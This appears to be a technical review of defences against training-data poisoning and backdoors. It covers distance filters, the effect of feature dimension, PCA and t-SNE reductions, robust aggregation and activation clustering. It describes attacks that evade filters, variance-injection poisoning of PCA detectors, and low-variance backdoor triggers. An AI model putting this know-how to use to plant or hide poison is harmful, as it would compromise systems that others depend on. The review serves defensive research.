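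Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *TraceGuard* that a few poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction to have much effect. Their filter for image-text data looks for patterns this coordination may leave, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. A filter based on local density removed only 7.4% of the poison.

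They then let attackers adapt to the new filter. Against one backdoor attack, changing both the images and the wording cut the share of poison the filter removed to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate on an undefended model from 87% to 8%. The attacker evaded the filter by giving up most of the coordination that made the attack work. A different backdoor attack lost less of its effectiveness by adapting. When it used two alternative wordings, the filter caught only 13% of its poison, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Even without adaptation, the filter missed the first attack's poison at every poisoning rate below 5% that Li and colleagues tried.

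## Do measured failures follow the number of features?

If having many features makes distance-based filters fail, the filters should do worse on data sets with more features, and adding features to a single data set should make its poison harder to find. Nearly all the published evidence comes from comparing different data sets, which also differ in many other ways. In those comparisons, the failures follow the number of features only loosely.

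### A limit on what any attack can do

A filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the damage from any attack. Their defender uses a centroid filter and a slab filter together and knows the true class means, so poison cannot shift the filters. F is the set of points that pass both filters. The defender trains a support vector machine with weights θ, and ℓ(θ; x, y) is its penalty on a point x with label y. There are n clean points and εn poisoned ones, so ε here is the ratio of poisoned to clean points.

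Penalties are never negative, so the model's average penalty on clean data is at most its total penalty on all the data divided by n. The worst case for that quantity is

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n\Bigl[\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Bigr],$$

where D_p is the set of poisoned points. Calculating M directly would mean searching through every possible set. But in M the defender trains after the attacker has moved. If the attacker moves second, against a fixed model, the result can only be worse for the defender. It is also much easier to calculate, because the attacker's best reply is to put all the poison at the one permitted location with the largest penalty. So for every θ,

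$$M\;\le\;U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Any θ gives a valid limit, and the algorithm searches for one that makes U small. It finds the worst permitted point for the current model, adjusts the model to reduce U, and repeats both steps εn times. The lowest U along the way is the certified limit. The points it finds also form an attack, which shows how close real damage can come to the limit. A misclassified point has a penalty of at least 1, so U also limits the error rate.

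The certificate depends on the assumptions that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the clean points the filters remove do not matter much.

The formula also shows how extra features could help an attacker. Suppose the class means are 2m apart, θ points along the line joining them, and the defender uses only a centroid filter of radius r. The worst permitted point then has a penalty of

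$$1+\|\theta\|\,(r-m).$$

Irrelevant noisy features increase r roughly as √d and leave m unchanged. The slab filter blocks movement along the line between the means, but a trained model usually gives weight to other directions too, and in those directions only the radius limits the attacker.

MNIST-1-7 has 784 features, and Dogfish has 2,048, computed by a neural network. With 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the error stayed at or below 4% on both datasets, and the certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. On the IMDB film reviews, which have 89,527 word features, 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The Enron emails were also much easier to attack than the images. For both text collections, the certified limit was far above the damage the attack achieved, so the true worst case could be higher.

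### What else differs between the data sets

Steinhardt and colleagues attributed IMDB's weakness to dimension and irrelevant features, but they did not test this by adding or removing features, and the data sets also differ in several other properties. The last three columns of the table come from Suya and colleagues. Separation is the distance between the class means along the clean model's weights, divided by the spread within the classes. The final column divides the same distance by the width of the set of points an attacker may use when there is no filter.

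| Data set | Clean points | Features | Features per clean point | Error without poison | Separation | Separation relative to attacker's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.06 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.1 | 0.8% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 4,137 | over 5,100 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3.6 | 11.9% | 2.57 | 0.002 |

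From top to bottom, the number of features rises, the number of points per feature falls, and the attacker has more room relative to the gap between classes. Four data sets are too few to show which of these matters, but Enron and IMDB offer one clue. In the attacks by Koh and colleagues, 3% poison raised the error by 21 percentage points on Enron and 17 on IMDB, although IMDB has about 17 times as many features. Enron's classes are less well separated than IMDB's.

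The best support for the number of features comes from running the same attacks with and without filters. On Enron, the centroid and slab filters together prevented only a fifth of the extra error that poison caused. Suya and colleagues found that the same filters prevented 51% of it on Dogfish, where it fell from 8.7 points to 4.3, and 87% on MNIST-1-7, where it fell from 7.7 to 1.0. This is the order that the number of features would predict. (The MNIST-1-7 test used 10% poison and the others 3%, which if anything should have made MNIST-1-7 harder to defend.)

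But the filters did not become less restrictive as features increased. Relative to the gap between the classes, they reduced the attacker's room about elevenfold on Enron and only about twofold on the two image sets. Enron's classes were so close together to begin with that the remaining room was still enough to do harm.

### Large changes with the features held fixed

A realistic defender has to estimate the class means from data that include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated them this way, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, compared with at most 4% when the means came from clean data. The attack turned the line along which the slab filter measures, so that points far on the wrong side of the other class could pass. The data and the number of features had not changed, and the error was higher on MNIST-1-7, which has fewer features than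 Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, MNIST-1-7 remained safe.

Suya and colleagues changed other properties of MNIST-1-7 while keeping its 784 pixels. When they let poisoned pixels take values from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the damage caused by 3% poison rose from 2.4 points to 15.6. This experiment isolates the effect of the attacker's room, although such images could not exist. In a second experiment, they replaced images far from the boundary between the classes with copies of images close to it, and the damage rose from 2.4 points to 8.1. This change reduced the separation between the classes but also increased the attacker's relative room, so it does not isolate the effect of separation. The defender used no filter in either experiment, and Suya and colleagues regard the results as preliminary evidence of cause and effect.

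They also found that having many features and few points can help the attacker. On Dogfish, 3% poison raised the error to 31.8% on the test images but only to 6.5% on the clean training images. The attacker knew the test images and could exploit the model's capacity to fit the two sets differently. The certificate assumes that the two errors are close. The theorem behind that assumption allows a gap of order ρR/√n, where ρ limits the length of θ and R is the length of the longest data point. For Gaussian features, R grows as √d, so the allowed gap grows as √(d/n). More features can therefore weaken the guarantee even if the filter works as well as before, unless the defender collects more data or restricts the model further.

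### A table that does not fit its explanation

Müller and colleagues, who blame the curse of dimensionality, tested three filters on seven data sets with 10% poison. They also tested their own defence, which does not measure distances. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data, removes the points whose given labels have the lowest probability under the classifier, and repeats.

Their error rates are shares of all training points, as the random baseline of 0.09 implies, and their estimates of the amount of poison confirm this. On breast cancer data, for example, their defence missed poisoned points equal to 0.034 of the data and wrongly flagged clean points equal to 0.023, so it should have flagged 0.10 − 0.034 + 0.023 = 0.089 of the data, which is close to the 0.088 they report.

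Dividing the false-negative figures by 0.10 gives the share of the poison that each method missed:

| Data set | Features | Neighbours' labels | Neighbour distance | Local outlier factor | Müller and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 2 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 11% | 85% | 50% | 34% |
| Spambase | 57 | 51% | 97% | 75% | 55% |
| Clothing, two classes | 784 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
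| Clothing, three classes | 784 | 9% | 14% | 32% | 8% |
| Digits, two classes | 784 | 20% | 32% | 34% | 13% |
| Digits, three classes | 784 | 23% | 12% | 16% | 8% |

The filter that compares neighbours' labels made no false-positive or false-negative errors on the two-class clothing images, despite their 784 features and a training set of only about 100 clean images. It did worst on Spambase, where it also removed 11% of the clean emails. Its false negatives averaged 0.018, lower than the 0.022 for the defence meant to avoid the curse of dimensionality. However, that defence wrongly removed about half as many points on average (0.016 of the data, against 0.031), so it made fewer errors overall.

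Misses alone are an unfair comparison, because the filters flagged very different amounts of data. The neighbour-distance filter flagged 1.5% of Spambase and 21% of the three-class digits. With 10% poison, a filter that flags 1.5% must miss at least 85% of it, however good its scores are. On the digits the same filter caught most of the poison but also removed 14% of the clean images. Adding both kinds of error gives a fairer picture:

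| Filter | Average errors, 2 to 57 features | Average errors, 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 7.6% of all points | 2.8% |
| Neighbour distance | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 8.0% | 5.9% |

Only the neighbour-distance filter did worse on the images, and only slightly.

Spambase seems to be hard for reasons unrelated to distance. Müller and colleagues' own defence also performed worst on it, and without poison their classifier reached only 88% accuracy, compared with 94% or more on the other data sets. If the classes overlap, clean emails often have neighbours with the other label, and a classifier assigns low probability to many correct labels.

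Paudice and colleagues had found that a distance filter apparently removed all the poison from Spambase. They used 54 of its 57 features, so the number of features can hardly explain the difference. They had trusted data and faced a different attack, which may explain it. The three features they left out may also matter. Without rescaling, these three would dominate every distance, because they measure runs of capital letters and can reach the thousands, while the other features are percentages.

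### Experiments that change the dimension

Few experiments vary the number of features in a poisoned data set. Ding and colleagues did so in their experiment with artificial surfaces, where going from 50 to 200 features mattered less than making the surfaces more folded. Anderson and Phillips covered a wider range in their test with a tight cluster of poison, from 20 to 1,020 features with 500 Gaussian points. Pruning by distance did considerably worse than the corrected spectral filter in that test.

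This supports the view that distance is the wrong quantity to test, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of dimension than it might seem. The poison, a tenth of the points at a distance of √d, moves an unfiltered mean by 0.1√d. Ordinary sampling error, with 450 clean points, is about √(d/450). Both grow as √d, so the poison shifts the mean about 2.1 times as much as sampling error does, whether there are 20 features or 1,020. An increase in the final error with d is therefore not evidence that a filter is getting worse. The experiment also measured the error of a mean, but a count of the poisoned points removed would be better evidence about detection.

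Anomaly detection research offers a closer test, though with natural or simulated anomalies rather than poison. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) compares 14 detectors on 46 real data sets and adds irrelevant noise features, up to half the original number. Every method got worse. The local outlier factor deteriorated severely, while distance to the nearest neighbours remained competitive. But a 50% increase in features is small. By the earlier formula for a centroid filter, it would weaken a fixed signal by only 18%, compared with 90% for a hundredfold increase.

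Even with no added noise, nearest-neighbour distance was notably weak on anomalies that formed clusters, though it was the best detector of anomalies scattered far from the data. The data sets had the same features in both cases, so this fits the view that coordination among poisoned points defeats such filters.

The newest theoretical work varies the dimension but does not include a filter. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses backdoor attacks on linear classifiers as the ratio of features to training points changes. The attacker shifts examples from one class by a trigger of length α and gives them the other label. The model's response to the trigger peaks at a finite α, whether there are fewer features than training points or more, because the model can fit very distant points without learning much from them.

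For squared-error training with equal variance in every direction, more points than features and almost no penalty on large weights, their formula puts the peak close to α = 1/√ε. With 5% poison this is about 4.5, however many features there are. If the class means are two units apart, the poisoned points lie about 4.9 from the centre of their new class. A centroid filter detected a similar displacement, of 5, about half the time with 100 features and 7% of the time with 10,000. This suggests that the best backdoor would become harder for such a filter to find as features and training points increased together. Flynn and colleagues also show that the most effective trigger of a given length lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. Plain distance gives no extra weight to a shift in that direction.

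Other recent papers vary the length of an embedding. *SAGE* reports the best results with 256 numbers per image and slightly worse ones with 512, but it measured accuracy on clean images, not detection of poison. *Enhancing BGP Security by Understanding BGP's Language with LLMs* (2025) tested embeddings of 16 to 128 numbers for detecting anomalous internet routing, and 16 worked best. Changing the length of an embedding also changes what information it holds, so neither result shows the effect of dimension alone.

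### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would add different kinds of features to one data set. The displaced-point example shows what to expect. Clean points have 100 independent Gaussian features, and the attacker shifts each poisoned point by half a unit in every feature, for a total displacement of 5 units. The centroid filter again removes 5% of clean points.

| Features added | Total features | Directions in which clean data vary | Chance of removing a poisoned point |
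|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | about 50% |
| 9,900 that are always zero | 10,000 | 100 | about 50% |
| 9,900 of independent noise | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 7% |
| 9,900 of independent noise, with the poison shifted by half a unit in each | 10,000 | 10,000 | almost 100% |

Adding features that are zero for every data point doesn't change the distances between points, and neither does rotating the data afterwards so that every feature varies. A distance-based filter therefore makes exactly the same decisions as before, so the number of features cannot by itself make it fail. Experiments are needed to find out what the additional features in real data are like and how attackers use them.

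A test on real data could add each kind of feature to MNIST-1-7 in steps, up to a hundred times the original number. Each filter would see all the features, but the final classifier would train only on the original pixels, so its error without poison and the separation between the classes would stay the same. Each filter would remove the same share of clean points at every step. The experimenters would also report how often each filter ranked a random poisoned point above a random clean one, which does not depend on a cut-off. They would run everything twice, once with a fixed number of training points and once with a number that grew in proportion to the features.

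Experimenters would also have to vary the attacker's behaviour separately. In one set of runs, the poison would keep its original pixels and receive the same added noise as clean points. If filters failed here, the cause would be lost contrast. In a second set, the attacker would design new poison for each filter and each number of features, and could leave out the noise to allow a larger displacement. If a spectral filter still worked in these runs and a centroid filter did not, that would favour the view that distance is the wrong quantity. A third set would force the poisoned points apart. If a nearest-neighbour filter failed with the original 784 pixels but recovered once the points were apart, coordination would be the cause of the failure. For the centroid and slab filters, the experimenters could also calculate Steinhardt and colleagues' limit at every step, to avoid crediting a filter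 with success that was due to a weak attack.

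## Does reducing the dimension restore detection?

If irrelevant noise features hide a poisoned point, removing them before measuring distances should expose it again. In the example at the end of the last section, 9,900 noise features cut a centroid filter's chance of removing the poisoned point from about 50% to 7%. Dropping exactly those features would undo the loss, but defenders don't know which ones they are, so they use general methods for reducing the dimension, which differ in what they keep.

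### What survives a reduction

Take again the Gaussian example with d = 10,000 features and a poisoned point displaced by 5 in one direction. Suppose the defender keeps m directions, which contain a share q of the squared displacement. The signal for a centroid filter, in standard deviations, is then

$$\frac{25\,q}{\sqrt{2m}} .$$

Before the reduction from d dimensions to m, the poisoned points' average squared distance was shifted by 25/√(2d) standard deviations, so the reduction helps only if q, the fraction of the squared displacement it keeps, is larger than √(m/d). A defender who goes from 10,000 dimensions to 100 must keep more than a tenth of the squared displacement to gain anything. The table shows the possible outcomes for a filter that removes 5% of clean points.

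| What the defender keeps | Share of squared displacement | Signal, in standard deviations | Chance of removing the poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 features | 100% | 0.18 | about 7% |
| 100 random directions | 1% | 0.018 | 5.2% |
| 100 directions perpendicular to the displacement | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 100 directions including the displacement's | 100% | 1.8 | about 50% |
| The displacement's direction alone | 100% | 17.7 | over 99% |

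The second row describes random projection, which multiplies the data by a random matrix. It is popular because a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that it approximately preserves the distances between points. That guarantee is too loose to help here. Projecting onto 100 directions changes a typical distance by about 7%, but the displacement makes the poisoned point only 0.12% farther from the centre. Random projection makes this filter worse because it removes 99% of the squared displacement but only 90% of the noise's standard deviation.

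Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it works well if the poison is displaced along one of them. Many poisoned points with a shared displacement can also create such a direction, given enough data to estimate it, but a single point with a displacement of 5 cannot. PCA can miss poison in a direction with little variance, such as Flynn and colleagues' most effective backdoor trigger, because it discards those directions first.

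Feature selection keeps some of the original features, usually those that best predict the label. A displacement in a single feature is kept in full if that feature is selected and lost otherwise. If the attacker spreads the displacement evenly over all 10,000 features, any 100 of them contain 1% of its squared length, the same share that a random projection would keep.

The slab filter reduces the data to one dimension by projecting each point onto the line joining the class means. It is well suited to detecting points with flipped labels, because they are usually displaced along that line.

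Independent component analysis first rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, then looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. If 3% of the points are shifted by 5 in the same direction, the variance along that direction rises only from 1 to 1.73, which PCA would overlook if clean data varied much more in other directions. But the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, rises to about 5. The method needs plenty of data, because with fewer points than features, almost any single point will look extreme along some direction. Activation clustering, a defence against backdoors in image classifiers, reduces embeddings this way.

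Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, map the data, usually to two dimensions. They are designed to keep neighbours together and largely do not preserve distances, so the formula above does not apply to them.

### A filter on reduced data

Few researchers have compared the same filter with and without dimension reduction. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) does so for a computer intrusion detector that learns a boundary around normal activity from normal examples alone. The detector's features are how often a program makes each kind of system call (a request to the operating system). The attacker adds records of real intrusions to the supposedly normal training data, up to 20 for every 100 genuine records.

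The most damaging strategy was to insert the intrusions farthest from the detector's boundary. Inserting fewer than 10 per 100 genuine records could reduce accuracy to 0.5, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues then filtered the data with DBSCAN. They applied PCA and a similar method, truncated singular value decomposition, only to the filter's input, and trained the detector on the original features of the records that the filter kept. The table shows accuracy for one type of intrusion, which creates a new user account.

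| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 0.85 |
| Filtered by Euclidean distance, all features | 0.84 |
| Filtered by cosine distance, all features | about 0.84 |
| Filtered by Manhattan distance, all features | about 0.76 |
| Filtered by Euclidean distance after PCA to 10 dimensions | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Filtered by Euclidean distance after truncated decomposition to 10 dimensions | 0.80 to 0.86 |

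Zhang and colleagues concluded that neither reduction obviously improved the results. But the filter had already repaired almost all the damage without reduction, so there was little left to improve. The test set also had only about 166 records, so the range from 0.80 to 0.89 amounts to about 15 records. The result shows that this filter did not need a reduction, but it provides little evidence on whether reduction helps filters that fail.

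Their comparison of distances also depends on the settings. Squared distance did badly, possibly because its radius was too large. DBSCAN only checks whether a distance is below the radius, so if this was squared Euclidean distance, squaring the radius as well would have given exactly the same clusters as Euclidean distance. The researchers used a radius of 0.3 for Euclidean distance, which is equivalent to 0.09 for squared distance, but they set the squared-distance radius to 0.21.

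### Reducing what the classifier learns from

Defenders can also train the final classifier on the reduced data. Displacement in the discarded directions then cannot affect the classifier, so a filter does not need to detect it. Used this way, reduction is itself a defence, and most of the favourable evidence concerns this use.

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied classifiers that give each input the most common label among its k nearest training points. The attacker adds points with a chosen label to change the predictions for a pool of target inputs. With k = 1, an added point changes a target's prediction if it lies closer than the target's current nearest neighbour. Each target is therefore the centre of a ball that extends to its nearest neighbour, and the best place for a poisoned point is where the most balls overlap.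 Finding that place is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but the researchers could do it exactly for small problems.

On artificial Gaussian data, one added point captured the following share of ten targets, averaged over training sets of 8 to 128 points:

| Features | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets captured | 27% | 37% | 53% | 83% | 100% |

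Hubs may explain this. With two features, a target usually has a close neighbour, so the ball around it is small. With 32 features, a poisoned point near the centre can lie inside most of the balls.

Vartanian and colleagues then used PCA on two real data sets, the MNIST images of handwritten digits (784 features) and HAPT, a set of phone-sensor recordings of people's movements (561 features). Before the reduction, ten poisoned points changed the predictions for more than half of the 50 targets in each pool. Reducing MNIST to 32 dimensions cut the attacker's success by 26% with one poisoned point and 12% with 20. On HAPT, PCA cut it by only 8% to 11%. The next table shows how much PCA raised the classifier's error without poison.

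| Dimensions | Error on MNIST | Error on HAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| 128 | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 32 | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 43.1% |

With only 1,000 test examples, differences of about one percentage point could be due to chance. At 32 dimensions, the defence barely raised the error on MNIST, but on HAPT it raised the error by more than a quarter for a smaller benefit. Using far fewer dimensions ruined both classifiers. Even at 32 dimensions, most of the attack's effect remained, and the attacker apparently added points after the reduction, so they could not distort the components.

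Newer results are less encouraging. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested PCA and three feature selection methods on malware data with more than 260 features and 16 classes. One method shuffles each feature's values and keeps the features whose shuffling hurts accuracy most. Another repeatedly retrains a model and drops the least important features. The third ranks each feature by how much it reveals about the label.

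The experiments tested two kinds of poisoning separately, flipping 5% or 15% of the labels near the boundary between classes and planting a backdoor in 20% of the training data. The four dimension-reduction methods only marginally changed the damage to nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. All four helped a support vector machine, with the shuffling method best overall. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, choosing features by what they reveal about the label made both kinds of poisoning more harmful.

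Meymani and Razavi-Far measure success as the accuracy lost to the attack before the reduction minus the accuracy lost after it. This can overstate a reduction's benefit, because one that lowers accuracy on clean data by five points and leaves accuracy under attack unchanged scores a gain of five points. Their backdoor was also very faint, adding 0.01 to every other feature. If they added it to the standardised data, it moved each point by only about 0.11 in total, far too little for a distance-based filter to detect with or without a reduction.

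### Robust training with fewer parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for using fewer dimensions, but for robust aggregation rather than filtering. Robust aggregation keeps every point and limits its influence on each training step. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients, which are the model changes computed from individual points. With averaging, an attacker who can choose any features needs only one poisoned point to produce any linear model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with, for example, the geometric median or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them.

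Hoang considers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest points and P poisoned ones. If

$$D\;\ge\;169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2},$$

the attacker can pick any target model and almost always find P poisoned points that make it a stationary point, where training stops. This holds for both the geometric median and the clipped mean. The theorem assumes that honest features are isotropic, meaning that their distribution looks the same in every direction. It also requires at least 1,024 parameters and at least 6,272 D ln D honest points. It doesn't prove that training will reach the target from every starting point.

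The proof is simplest for linear regression with the geometric median. The attacker labels the poisoned points exactly as the target model would, so their gradients are zero at the target. Because the geometric median minimises total distance, each of the H honest gradients pulls it away from zero with one unit of force, regardless of its length, and the P zero gradients can hold it there against a combined pull of up to P. Honest gradients point in almost random directions when D is large, so their pulls mostly cancel. Hoang shows that the average pull is at most 12/√D per honest point, and that random variation adds at most H/√D to the total. The combined pull is therefore at most 13H/√D, which is no more than P when D is at least 169H²/P².

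This attack would defeat a distance-based filter too. In linear regression, the attacker can draw the poisoned points' features from the same distribution as the clean points' features and choose only the labels. A filter that uses only the features could not tell the two apart, however far the defender reduced the dimension. Having fewer parameters still helps the defender, because the clean points' gradients then cancel each other less and the attacker needs more poisoned points to counteract them.

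With one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem would then require about 150 billion honest points. With fewer honest points, a variant of the proof still applies if there are enough poisoned points. The number of poisoned points needed grows more slowly than the number of honest points.

In Hoang's experiments, which used two other aggregation rules, poisoning did harm well below the threshold. There were 5,000 honest points and a true linear model in which the i-th feature had weight 1/√i, so later features mattered less. The defender trained on only the first d features. As d grew, the error under attack first fell and then rose, eventually exceeding that of a model with every weight at zero. The best d fell as the amount of poison rose. With all 5,000 features, two poisoned gradients seriously damaged linear regression under a trimmed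 mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate.

Dropping features reduces accuracy even if training is perfect. In this example, a model that uses the first 100 features can explain at most 57% of the variation in the labels. Reducing the dimension is also harder in practice than in this experiment, where the defender knew which features mattered most. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, Hoang instead varied the number of random features computed from the pixels. As that number grew, the error again fell and then rose, with at most one poisoned gradient per 100 honest ones.

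### Poisoning the reduction itself

A reduction fitted to the training data is also fitted to the poison, which can help or hurt a filter depending on which components the filter measures. Suppose the attacker again places 3% of 10,000-feature data at a distance of 100 in one direction. With enough data, that direction becomes the first principal component. Within the top 100 components, the poison still lies about 97 from the mean, while clean points lie only about 10 from it, so a centroid filter easily removes the poison. A subspace filter misses it because it measures only the part of each point that lies outside the top components.

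Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, exploited this weakness in a detector of unusual internet traffic. The detector measured traffic on 54 links of Abilene, an American research network. It used four principal components to describe normal traffic and raised an alarm when too much traffic fell outside them. In the week before flooding a victim along one route, the attacker added varying amounts of junk traffic along that route. This turned the components towards the route, so the later flood looked normal.

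*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also considered an unrealistically powerful attacker who knew all present and future traffic. The table combines results from both papers.

| Attacker | Added traffic on the poisoned route | Floods the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | None | 4% |
| Knows the traffic on one link | 4% | 8% |
| Knows the traffic on one link | 10% | 24% |
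| Knows all traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| Knows all traffic, including future traffic | 30% | about 90% |

An attacker could also work gradually. In simulated traffic, increasing the volume by about 5% each week for three weeks was enough to hide half the floods. The detector retrained weekly on the traffic it had not flagged, so each week's poison made the next week's look more normal. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more principal components did not help.

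Their defence, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. For values r₁, …, r_n along a direction, this is

$$1.486\times\operatorname{median}_i\,\bigl|\,r_i-\operatorname{median}_j r_j\,\bigr| .$$

A few extreme values can raise a variance without limit but barely change a median. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. In one example with 35% poisoning, the ordinary first principal component turned sharply towards the attacked route, while the robust one moved much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the defence greatly reduced the attacker's success and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

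Robust components suit filters that measure the part of each point that the components leave out, but they could harm a centroid filter that measures distance within the components. If clean data vary strongly in directions other than the poison's, a robust method will leave out the poison's direction, and the centroid filter will no longer measure the poison's displacement along it.

Feature selection is vulnerable as well. Xiao et al. (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure Against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked LASSO, a form of linear regression that selects features by setting the weights of the others to zero. In malware detection, poison making up less than 5% of the training samples made LASSO's choice of features almost random. A random choice of 100 features out of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of keeping a displacement confined to one feature.

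### Maps that preserve neighbours

A two-dimensional map from t-SNE often shows clear clusters, which makes it tempting to look for poison there. Instead of distances, the method tries to preserve affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where the method adjusts σ_i to give every point about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the map to reproduce these affinities as closely as it can, after averaging the two directions for each pair.

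Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The map therefore stays the same even if C is so large that all the distances become nearly equal. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to prove that any data set with clusters has a counterpart with almost no separation between clusters and exactly the same possible maps. A filter that deletes small clusters from such a map might delete clean points that barely differ from the rest.

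The opposite problem affects outliers. A point's affinities for all the others add up to 1, however far away it is, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large data set no stationary t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, provided that width is at least one unit. In practice the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the width. They also mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 features each. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, but t-SNE mixed them together. A distance-based filter applied to the t-SNE map would have lost the signal present in the original data.

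Poison can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters with 2,000 features, which t-SNE separated clearly. When they added one point at the overall mean, both clusters disappeared from the map. The added point acts as a hub and takes up much of the other points' affinity. The PCA plot still showed both clusters, with the added point between them.

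The attack also worked on real text embeddings, though it needed more points. In a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 poisoned points halved a standard measure of how well the t-SNE map separated the topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not reduce the separation, because the map absorbed them into the existing clusters. In artificial data, a single poisoned point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several points could change the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably.

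## Do the features of image classifiers separate the poison?

The general methods in the last section preserve the directions in which the data vary most, or each point's neighbours, and these may not reveal the poison. The later layers of a trained image classifier instead compute features that help predict the label, and in a backdoor attack the trigger predicts the label. Several defences therefore train a network on the suspect data, compute an embedding of every training image, and look for poison among the embeddings.

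### Why training might expose a trigger

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of airplanes and labels them as birds. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features. If those values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by at most 1.7 units, while two random images are nearly 20 units apart. A filter that measures distances between images using their pixel values is therefore very unlikely to detect the trigger.

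Suppose the poisoned images are airplanes with one changed pixel, labeled as birds. The network has to classify them as birds while still recognizing other airplanes, and the changed pixel is the only systematic difference between the two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training therefore amplifies this trigger until the network's features separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. When they applied a spectral filter directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak, but the same filter worked on many of the network's later layers.

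This improvement does not come from having fewer features. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used a network of nearly the same design, with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, more than the image contains.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups among the images that share a label. Their method has five steps:

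1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the output of the last hidden layer for each training image.
3. Separate these embeddings by class, and reduce each class to 10 dimensions by independent component analysis.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which minimises the points' squared distances to their cluster's centre.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

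Chen and colleagues justify reducing the number of dimensions by citing Aggarwal and colleagues on distance concentration. Six, ten and fourteen dimensions gave about the same results.

In a test of the method on MNIST digits, the attacker inverted a small pattern of pixels in one corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. In a test on photographs of traffic signs, the attacker put a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The method made no errors, whether 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned.

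Running the same reduction and clustering on the raw pixels of the digits lowered accuracy to 58.6% and the F1 score to 15.8%, about what a defender would get by flagging half the images at random. Both versions clustered the data in 10 dimensions, so the difference came from the learned features.

The poison in these tests was also mislabelled. Chen and colleagues found that the embeddings of poisoned images lay close to those of clean images from their original class. Training a network to distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs already tends to separate their embeddings, however the network represents the sticky note. This also explains why the method still worked when the researchers merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes, since training had not required the network to distinguish the digits within the merged class. An attack with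 correct labels would remove this source of separation.

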